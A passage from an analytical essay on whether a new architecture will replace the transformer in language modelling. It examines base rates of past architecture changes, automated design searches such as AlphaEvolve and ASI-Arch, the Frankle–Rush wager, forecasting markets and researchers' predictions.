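The two also disagree about DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess from scratch. Byrnes cites it as a system that is hard to bring up to human level but easy to improve beyond that. Greenblatt estimates that every tenfold increase in compute improved its play by two to four standard deviations, measured against the spread of human players. Going from a skilled player to well beyond the world champion would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AI he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so covering the same distance, around 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. If training compute kept growing fivefold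 a year and algorithms stayed the same, that increase would take more than six years.

Byrnes replied that today's language models resemble the older Go programs, which played decently before AlphaGo overtook them. But Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models will do a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrives, which is unlike the sudden change Byrnes describes.

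Another commenter argued that because natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably contains many separately useful inventions, perhaps 20. Researchers might find a few, build something impressive and then spend years on the rest. Byrnes answered that a partly finished version would probably do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed by it.

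In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he adds that improvements in language models depend heavily on data and compute, that a brain-like system would need little of either, and that the gradual history of language models may therefore be a poor guide to how such a system would develop. This is fair, but it sets aside the best evidence on how AI research proceeds and offers little to replace it. The brain is strong evidence that learning from far less data is possible, but it gives almost no indication of how quickly engineers could copy it or whether the first copies would be cheap.

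### Which of the claimed defects remain

Language models have overcome some of these supposed limits since the programmes began. In early 2025 the best models scored a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and many people took this as evidence that language models could only repeat patterns from their training data. By July 2026 their best score was above 90%. TRM, which its supporters had presented as a way around the problem, had reached 8%.

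A score above 90% makes it hard to argue that language models can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, but it doesn't prove that they can do so in every field. Developers knew the puzzle format and could train on many similar puzzles, so part of the improvement may be specific to coloured grids.

Another of LeCun's arguments has weakened. He has often said that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is fully correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can detect and correct errors, and a time horizon of at least 16 hours would be impossible if every wrong token made the whole answer wrong.

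The claim that imitation sets a ceiling is harder to judge. It may well be true of pure imitation, but developers now add reinforcement learning, so it no longer describes the systems people use. Byrnes's example of building a company alone is a much harder test, and the models are still far from passing it. OpenAI's researchers still have to help its models with many tasks that last only a few hours.

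Language models are still weak at learning after training. They can keep notes, search old conversations and read a million tokens at once, but use doesn't normally change their parameters. A model has to reread its notes each time, whereas an employee develops skill from a year at a company. Long contexts make this less of a problem for many jobs. Silver and Sutton's proposal that agents learn from a continuous stream of experience would address it directly, but proofs and Atari games don't test whether an agent can keep learning for years without forgetting what it learned before.

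Language models also still need far more data than people do. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13, while Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as many. A model that can solve a puzzle from three examples hasn't closed this gap, because it needed trillions of tokens first.

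## Would faster progress bring a successor sooner?

Faster progress could bring a successor sooner, because it makes experiments cheaper and lets AI systems search for new designs. But the same compute and AI systems also improve the transformer. How much the arrival date changes depends on how good the undiscovered alternatives are, which cannot be inferred from a growth rate.

### How often the leading design has changed

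Language modelling has had three leading designs. The first was the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it by counting. For sequences of three words, the formula is

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁w₂w₃) / count(w₁w₂)

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and most of them never occur in any training text. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which came before the transformer, handled unseen sequences by learning which words are used in similar ways. They could also use words from much further back in the text.

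| Design | Influential early paper | Led language modelling from about | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model | 1948 (Claude Shannon) | 1980 | 32 years |
| LSTM | 1997 (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber) | 2013 | 16 years |
| Transformer | 2017 (Vaswani and colleagues) | 2018 | 1 year |

The dates in the third column are approximate, because speech recognition, translation and other fields switched at different times.

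The shrinking lag is not clear evidence of acceleration, because the transformer built on earlier work. Translation researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014. Linear attention, the idea behind most of today's hybrids, dates from 2020. Six years later, some leading models use it alongside ordinary attention, but none uses it as a full replacement.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, but this hasn't obviously shortened the transformer's time as the leading architecture, which is already longer than the LSTM's.

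### Three rough base rates

By a crude estimate, there is a 15% chance that a new design replaces the transformer within three years. The standard design has been replaced twice in the 36 years since 1990, when n-gram models were standard. If replacements arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−3 × 2/36).

Laplace's rule of succession uses only the time since the last replacement. After n years without a replacement, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Nine years have passed since the transformer paper, so the estimated chance of three more years without a replacement is 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 = 10/13. The estimated chance of a replacement within those three years is therefore about 23%.

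The last method assumes that we are seeing the transformer at a random point in its life. Under that assumption, a design of age a lasts at least another t years with probability a/(a + t). The transformer is nine years old, so this method gives it a 75% chance of lasting three more years and a 25% chance of being replaced in that time.

These answers agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Laplace's rule and the age rule both rely only on the fact that nine years have passed. The estimate from past replacements relies on two events, and a 95% confidence interval for their rate gives probabilities from 2% to 45%. Starting the count in 1980 instead of 1990 lowers that estimate from 15% to 12%.

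The meaning of "successor" matters even more:

| Sense of "successor" | Record | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with altered parts | Many since 2017 | Has already happened |
| Language model without attention | None has led in nine years | 23% by Laplace's rule |
| System not built on language modelling | None has led in the six years since GPT-3 | 30% by Laplace's rule |
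| The same, counted from 1990 | None in 36 years | 7.5% by Laplace's rule |

The last two rows describe the same event. Their results differ fourfold because it isn't clear when language modelling became the dominant approach. It has been the usual way to build text predictors for decades, but it has been the main route to general-purpose AI only since about 2020. The 30% also makes the most radical change look more likely than the milder one above it, but that ordering comes more from the method than from anything about AI.

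None of these calculations uses a growth rate. Computing power was already growing exponentially between 1990 and 2026, so the 15% includes the effect of ordinary exponential growth. Someone who wants to justify a higher chance has to argue that replacements will come more often than before. If faster progress doubled the rate of replacement, the chance would rise from 15% to 28%.

### Cheaper experiments and more researchers

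Faster progress in hardware could bring a successor sooner by letting researchers test more ideas. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the same experiment costs about a fifth as much after four years. More researchers, human or artificial, can also propose more designs to test.

How much it helps to run more experiments depends on how the quality of new ideas varies. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and researchers pick ideas at random. The best of 100 ideas will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. The best of n ideas improves roughly as √(2 ln n), so if the number of experiments grows exponentially, the best result improves only with the square root of time.

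Exceptional ideas may be more common than a bell curve implies. If the chance of a gain larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x, a hundred times as many experiments will raise the best gain about a hundredfold. The history of language models, with one very large gain from the transformer and dozens of small ones, fits this pattern a little better than a bell curve. But one large gain is far too little evidence to establish the shape of the curve, and researchers don't pick ideas at random, as this calculation assumes they do.

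### AlphaEvolve

Progress could bring a successor sooner most directly through AI systems that search for one themselves. Dubach argues that these systems will make language-model designs change "faster than any previous architectural transition".

His main example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple first program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). The user typically also provides an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

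1. It chooses some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini language models suggest changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. A database stores the results for the next round.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes tests of the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution for about 75% of them and improved on it for 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources and made one implementation of attention up to 32.5% faster.

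AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training was a 23% speed-up of one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. The routine therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Matching the transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments would take over 200 separate savings of 1%.

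A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reported a circuit design for the company's next AI chips and said that a customer, Klarna, had doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Both announcements are companies' own accounts. The later one mentions work on "neural network building blocks" but gives no results for it. The gains it reports for AI training make existing designs cheaper to run, so AlphaEvolve has so far strengthened the transformer's position.

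Simpler methods sometimes do as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) had a language model write a batch of programs, showed it a random selection of those that ran, regardless of how well they performed, and asked for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. It did much worse on others, including one where AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions and the simple method fitted 438. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

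The way people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large. Replacing the LSTM's running memory with attention was more like rewriting the problem than finding a better answer to the old one, and present systems leave that kind of rewriting to people.

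Setting up the problem can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, although Google DeepMind says it prepared most of its mathematical experiments within hours.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematics and programming problems. The most common edit adjusted numerical settings, even though changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A search that spends much of its time repeating earlier work will benefit less from extra compute, though none of the tasks involved designing a neural network.

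### AI systems that design architectures

A second 2025 project searched directly for new architectures. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, the first version of its paper, claimed to have established a scaling law for scientific discovery. The current version, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), is titled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

In the ASI-Arch system, one AI agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the model, and a third analyses the result for the next round. All the designs were variants of DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that uses the delta rule. The search started with 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the team's filters. The team retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what the team called state-of-the-art results.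 It also trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters.

| Models with 1.3 billion parameters | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Best new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks used during the search | 55.8 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Six new benchmarks | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| All 14 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.0 |

Luck must have played some part in which designs won, and some early readers suspected that it was the whole explanation. The first round used only 500 questions per benchmark, which gives an error of about 0.7 points in the average of eight benchmarks. The later rounds should have removed most of the designs that were only lucky. But the best design's lead over DeltaNet fell from 1.5 points on the benchmarks used in the search to 0.25 on the new ones, as you would expect if the search had partly selected for the benchmarks it used.

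The comparison also favors the new designs because every model trained on the same number of tokens instead of for the same time. The five finalists needed at least 40% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18 to 32% more slowly, so DeltaNet could have processed 21 to 48% more text in the same time. The comparison did not include a transformer.

Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which is the basis of the "scaling law". That number doesn't show how much better the designs are. A hundred designs that each beat DeltaNet by half a point don't add up to a gain as large as the transformer's.

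The search also stayed close to what people already knew. The team asked a language model to classify the source of each design's ideas. It attributed 52% of the ideas to the human research papers supplied to the system and 10% to original thinking. By the same classification, original thinking accounted for 7% of the ideas in the 105 best designs.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a search with the same 1,773 rounds and the same 105 successful designs, so it is probably not an independent confirmation.

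In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues published a better-controlled search in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but kept private notes, and the software gave more turns to those whose ideas had worked. In 80 rounds, the agents trained and tested 63 designs, each with 150 million parameters and the same training compute.

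The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector m to the usual memory grid S. It predicts the value stored under a key k as m + Sk, then corrects its errors by first adjusting m and then using S to fit whatever error remains. Four agents contributed to it in turn. One agent's revision improved text prediction but harmed recall, and another agent used that failure to work out the right order for the corrections.

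At 1.3 billion parameters, the design beat three human-designed linear-attention models in every category. Its lead over the strongest starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2, changed a great deal between tests:

| | Score used in the search, 150 million parameters | Full test, 150 million | Full test, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of details from the text | +21.1 points | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |
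| Common-sense reasoning | +0.2 points | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |

The search's reward came mainly from an easier version of the recall test, and little of that gain remained in the larger model. The improvement in common sense appeared only in the larger model. Liu and colleagues trained each design once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Their experiment also bears on whether more AI researchers would help. When none of the 16 agents had a special background, the search found its best design in round 22 of 80. When the agents had different backgrounds, it found a better design in round 68. Each version ran only once, but the result fits other work on automated design. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models tend to propose a narrow set of familiar designs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) finds that their proposals improve a network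 quickly and then stop helping, after which conventional search can improve it further. Millions of identical AI researchers might therefore exhaust the same ideas.

### Why promising designs fail to transfer

A design that does best in a small test still needs further testing. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that many brought no improvement.

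Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained each version of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also retrained the unmodified model with different random starting values to measure how much scores varied by chance. Because 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success, they used a stricter threshold. Two changes passed as improvements, five were clearly harmful, and the other 12 were inconclusive.

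The team then trained some of the versions at 3 billion parameters:

| Change | Effect at 1.2 billion | Effect at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick (sets below-average attention weights to zero) | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| HybridNorm (moves a rescaling step) | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU (rescales queries and keys, changes a function) | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Attention Residuals | −6.1 | −6.7 |
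| Sigmoid attention (weights no longer add up to one) | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm was one of the two clear improvements at the smaller size, but all three attempts to train with it at 3 billion parameters failed. The seven promising changes that did finish training at that size all still helped, but their ranking changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. Small tests may therefore be good at showing whether a change helps but poor at showing which helps most.

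They can also lead researchers to reject something useful. Attention Residuals did badly at both sizes, yet Moonshot AI uses them in the far larger Kimi K3. The method may need a very large model, or Zhao and colleagues may have used a version or training settings that didn't suit it. They deliberately kept the settings the same for every change, which makes the comparison fair but favors the design that engineers originally chose those settings for.

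Even loss, the usual measure of progress, can be misleading. The model with sigmoid attention had a loss only 2.4% higher than the unmodified model's, but its accuracy collapsed. An automated search that selected designs by loss alone might have kept this one.

All these changes were to the transformer itself, but comparisons between different architectures face the same problem. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including transformers and networks without attention, and found that the best one could change with scale.

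Proof therefore requires large training runs, and these are getting more expensive. The biggest runs in the search by Liu and colleagues used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/640,000 of the compute for Grok 4. Each year, a small experiment of fixed size gets cheaper, while the cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5-fold. If leading runs grow fivefold a year, an experiment at 1% of their scale today will be at 0.2% next year. A company can test more candidates than before, but it learns less from each test about the scale it cares about.

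### Chips and software made for the incumbent

A new design also has to run well on existing equipment. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. For instance, researchers knew how to train multi-layer neural networks in the 1980s, but these networks became popular only around 2012, when graphics chips made training fast enough. Transformers also benefited because they suit parallel chips.

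Automated searches build this advantage into their rules. ASI-Arch stops any training run that is more than twice as slow as its baseline. Liu and colleagues reject designs that take at least 1.2 times as long per training step as Gated DeltaNet-2. These limits are sensible for finding something useful now, but they rule out any design that needs a different kind of chip.

AI could ease the software half of the problem. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimizing a low-level routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Immature software was one of MiniMax's reasons for returning to full attention, and it would matter much less if AI could quickly write fast code for any new design. Chips are harder to change, because a new one takes years to develop and companies design it for the models they already run. This is least of a problem for the rivals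 closest to the transformer. Linear attention, for example, also consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so it can run efficiently on chips bought for transformers.

### From a growth rate to a date

To estimate from growth rates when a successor will arrive, you need to know how efficient a particular rival is relative to the transformer and how that changes with scale. Suppose a rival is a tenth as efficient as the transformer at today's largest scale, but its relative efficiency rises as compute to the power 0.39, the rate at which the transformer gained on the LSTM. It would match the transformer when training runs are 10^(1/0.39), or about 370, times larger. That would take 3.7 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and 15 years if it grows only as fast as price-performance.

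Now suppose that the rival's tenfold disadvantage is the same at every scale. Larger training runs cannot remove it, so the rival's methods must improve faster than the transformer's. If the transformer becomes three times as efficient each year and the rival four times, the gap closes in ln 10 / ln(4/3), or about eight years. Faster chips help both equally, so they don't change the date. If many AI researchers work mostly on the transformer and raise its yearly gain from 3 times to 3.5 times, the rival needs about 17 years.

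Compute grows at the same rate in both examples, so its growth can't show which example is more realistic. If that growth were double-exponential, the first rival would arrive sooner, but the second would be unaffected. Growth rates alone therefore can't predict when a successor will arrive. Such a prediction would also require measurements of how a real rival's efficiency changes with scale, and the few available differ between models. Ai2 predicts that the saving from Olmo Hybrid will grow with model size, whereas the diffusion model LLaDA improved with compute at about the same rate as conventional language models.

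## When do forecasters and researchers expect a successor?

Forecasters are nearly certain that transformers will still lead language modelling at the start of 2027. Few forecasts extend beyond that date, and those come from only a handful of people. Many prominent researchers expect a successor eventually, but most give no date, and several have founded companies that would profit if they were right.

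### The wager between Frankle and Rush

The best-known prediction is a bet between Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, "a Transformer-like model" still holds the record on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", the branch of computing that deals with human language. The wording appears on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a page where people bet play money on the outcome.

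In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush gave his reasons. S4, an early state-space model, had impressed him. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core was essentially the same. He hoped that a small laboratory could find something radically better in the next five years. He also doubted that the transformer had special powers, because it would be a big coincidence if the design that runs fastest on existing chips were also the most capable.

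Even so, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Large training runs take years of planning, so he expected developers to avoid major changes even if a better design existed. He also expected chipmakers to build hardware around the transformer, which would make alternatives even harder to explore. Potts suggested that Rush could still win if training became cheap enough for people to try new designs quickly. Small experiments have since become cheaper, but leading training runs cost far more, so the obstacle Rush described has grown at the frontier.

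Frankle called the idea that something will suddenly overtake the transformer "ahistorical" and felt "very good" about the bet, according to a podcast summary on TubeGraph, made after OpenAI released o1. He said good architectures take about a generation to find, and noted that he is only a year older than the LSTM. Researchers proposed many small changes to the early transformers, yet the models people train are still close to the original.

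He said LSTMs might have advanced as far as transformers if researchers had put the same effort into scaling them. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs fell further behind as compute grew, which suggests otherwise, but the models were small and possibly poorly tuned.

Frankle looks very likely to win. Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues, who checked the top ten models on every major benchmark and found that all were transformers. Kimi K3, the largest known hybrid, came later, but it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some doubt remains because those two companies don't publish their designs. If their best models are hybrids, the result depends on what "Transformer-like" means.

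### What counts as a transformer

The wager's wording has no rule for hybrids. A trader on Manifold asked about Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, but neither party to the bet answered. Another trader reported that Rush, when asked about mixture-of-experts models, said such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are transformers. That suggests a broad reading of "transformer", but the report is second-hand and doesn't cover hybrids.

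Rush hadn't decided about diffusion either. He told Potts he would have to ask Frankle whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, is built this way.

Other questions on Manifold do have rules, and the rules disagree:

- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* accepts anything "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications". A successor has to differ from transformers at least as much as they differ from recurrent networks.
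- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* excludes hybrids from counting as a loss for transformers.
- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A hybrid qualifies as a transformer only if attention does more than half the work of passing information between tokens. Linear attention counts towards that half, but state-space layers don't.
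- Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* treats "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture, provided that the model is also much better than earlier ones.

Applied to two known hybrids, these rules give different answers:

| Rule | Jamba | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable as a modified transformer | Probably a transformer | Probably a transformer |
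| Hybrids are not a loss for transformers | No loss | No loss |
| Attention, including linear attention, does over half the work | Not a transformer | Transformer |
| A significant fusion is a new architecture | New, if much better | Arguably new, if much better |

Whether a model passes the third rule depends largely on how researchers label its layers. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 74% of its layers and full attention in the rest, so it passes easily. It would fail if Moonshot AI had used Mamba-2 instead of linear attention, even though the two are very similar. Dubach notes that Gu and Dao, the researchers behind Mamba, proved in 2024 that state-space models and attention are two views of the same computation.

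The word "like" in "Transformer-like" seems to allow for models that use full attention in only a minority of layers, and a model that needs attention to recall details hasn't replaced attention. The natural reading therefore favours Frankle. If the term required full attention in most layers, Kimi K3 would also fail, since it uses full attention in only 26% of them.

### Two forecasting sites, two answers

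Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates into a single forecast. On Manifold, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Both sites have a question based on the wager, and the two forecasts differ widely.

will_aldred and elifland, in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, put it to Metaculus users in May 2024. The table gives the chance that transformers keep their position on each site.

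| Question | Date of forecast | Chance for transformers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lead on 1 January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus, same question | 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus, same question | By November 2025 | 98% | about 20 |
| Manifold, Frankle wins the wager | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold, same question | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |
| Manifold, keep dominance until 2028 | April 2026 | 85% | 6 |

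The Metaculus forecast rose partly because less time remained for transformers to be replaced. A 72% chance of surviving the 2.2 years from October 2024 implies a replacement risk of about 14% a year. At that annual risk, the chance of survival would have risen to 85% by November 2025. The actual forecast of 98% implies a risk of under 2% a year. Metaculus users therefore became much more confident in transformers, though a few new participants could have caused some of the change.

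An older question helps to explain the gap between the sites. Barnett posted *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* on Metaculus in 2020, asking about December 2025. Users put the probability at 85% in October 2024 and 94% in November 2025, with 66 participants. By then the question had less than a month left, and hardly anyone can have expected a new architecture to take over in that time. The remaining 6% more likely reflects worries about the wording, or old forecasts that users hadn't updated.

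Manifold's similar question about the start of 2026 stood at 97% in December 2025, with 70 traders. The two sites therefore nearly agreed when the deadline was close and Manifold's question had a clear rule. The wager's rule is vaguer, and a trader complained that its website had no details. A trader who thinks hybrids might count against Frankle has a reason to sell at 64% even without expecting attention to disappear.

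The wording can't explain the whole gap, because the Metaculus question about 2027 is no more precise. The way the sites combine opinions also matters. Metaculus uses a kind of median, so a few dissenters barely move it. On Manifold, a dissenter who stakes enough can hold the price down until someone bets against them. At 64%, a trader certain of Frankle's victory could gain at most 56% in play money and would have to wait until 2027 for it, so many people won't bother to bet.

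Trading on the wager has also been light. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold price rose eight points, while the number of traders grew by three and trading volume grew by about 2,000 units of play money. One trader who had bet on Rush said he sold because he now expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning, which competes for the same people and chips.

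The questions about later years are so thinly traded that their probabilities are weak evidence. The 85% in the last row corresponds to a 9% yearly risk of replacement, which is at the upper end of the rough base rates from past changes of architecture. But six people had traded only 155 units on that question, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000, so one newcomer could have moved the probability almost anywhere. The question about a significant advance by 2027 stood at 46% in August 2025, with three traders.

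In October 2025, the Manifold market *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* had ten traders and implied a 63% chance that the model would be transformer-like. Its creator resolves it by personal judgement, so traders are partly predicting the creator's opinion.

### What researchers have predicted

Researchers' statements are harder to score, because most of them have no deadline:

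| Person | Prediction | Made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Language models will no longer be the central part of AI systems | January 2025 | January 2030 |
| Ilya Sutskever | A system will learn as well as a person | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs | December 2025 | None |
| Sam Altman | A new architecture will bring as big a gain as the transformer did over the LSTM | Early 2026 | None |

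LeCun's prediction is the boldest of those with a date. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that the current kind of language model would last three to five years, and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would build a system around one. This contradicted the strategy of his employer at the time, Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. He has since founded AMI Labs, so he now has a large financial interest in being right. Nearly two years after the prediction, companies rely on language models more than they did. The five years end in 2030, but if a system combines a language model with a world model, people could disagree about which part is central and therefore about whether he was right.

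Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end", because there is only one internet to learn from. His claim was about data, and developers have since made much of their progress by training transformers further with reinforcement learning. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He did not say that such a system would need an architecture other than the transformer. According to Dubach, investors have valued Sutskever's company, SSI, at $32 billion, although it has about 20 employees and no revenue.

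Altman has not said when he expects a new architecture or how to measure the gain, which makes his bet on one harder to judge. Even the gain from LSTMs to transformers grows with the size of the training run, so no single number describes it. Marcus, who has long argued that scaling alone won't produce AGI, sees the bet as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI. But the two statements are compatible, because a better architecture could make AGI cheaper or bring it sooner even if transformers would eventually have produced it.

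In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to lead its architecture research, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). Two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer and some of his colleagues back from their start-up. The appointment shows that OpenAI considers the search for a successor worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that one is near, because an architecture team can also work on improving the transformer.

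Others have left large companies to look for a successor. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) describes how Jerry Tworek, once among the firmest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, concluded that it had not led to AGI and turned to next-generation architectures. Llion Jones, another inventor of the transformer and now chief technology officer of the start-up Sakana AI, said in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers, according to the VentureBeat article linked in achow's *'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers*. His remark expresses a research preference rather than a prediction. Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska in *What Comes After Transformers?* She has a commercial interest in a successor because her company, Pathway, is developing models that reason in an internal representation and learn from experience.

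People who expect present methods to keep working also have products to sell, and Dario Amodei's company depends on investors who share his view. He told a Morgan Stanley audience in March 2026, "We don't see a wall." Dubach takes him to be referring to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not ever larger pretraining runs. Transformers could keep improving steadily and someone could still find a better design, so Amodei and Altman could both be right.

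Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, holds a middle position. At an Axios event in December 2025 he said that developers should scale current systems as far as possible, because they would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, but his prediction is hard to prove wrong because it also allows for scaling to be enough.

Academics already disagreed before the latest models appeared. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho called transformers "definitely the way forward" and the culmination of three decades of good practice, though he did not claim to know what would come next. Melanie Mitchell said that whether transformers are the way forward depends on the goal, and that if the goal is human-level intelligence, the transformers of the time differed from brains in many ways.

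In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the largest survey on a related question. AAAI asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of the 475 respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". It did not ask what was missing or when someone would supply it. A researcher who wants to add long-term memory to a transformer could therefore give the same answer as one who wants to abandon transformers, so the result does not show that the field expects a successor to language models, although many people cite it as evidence of that.
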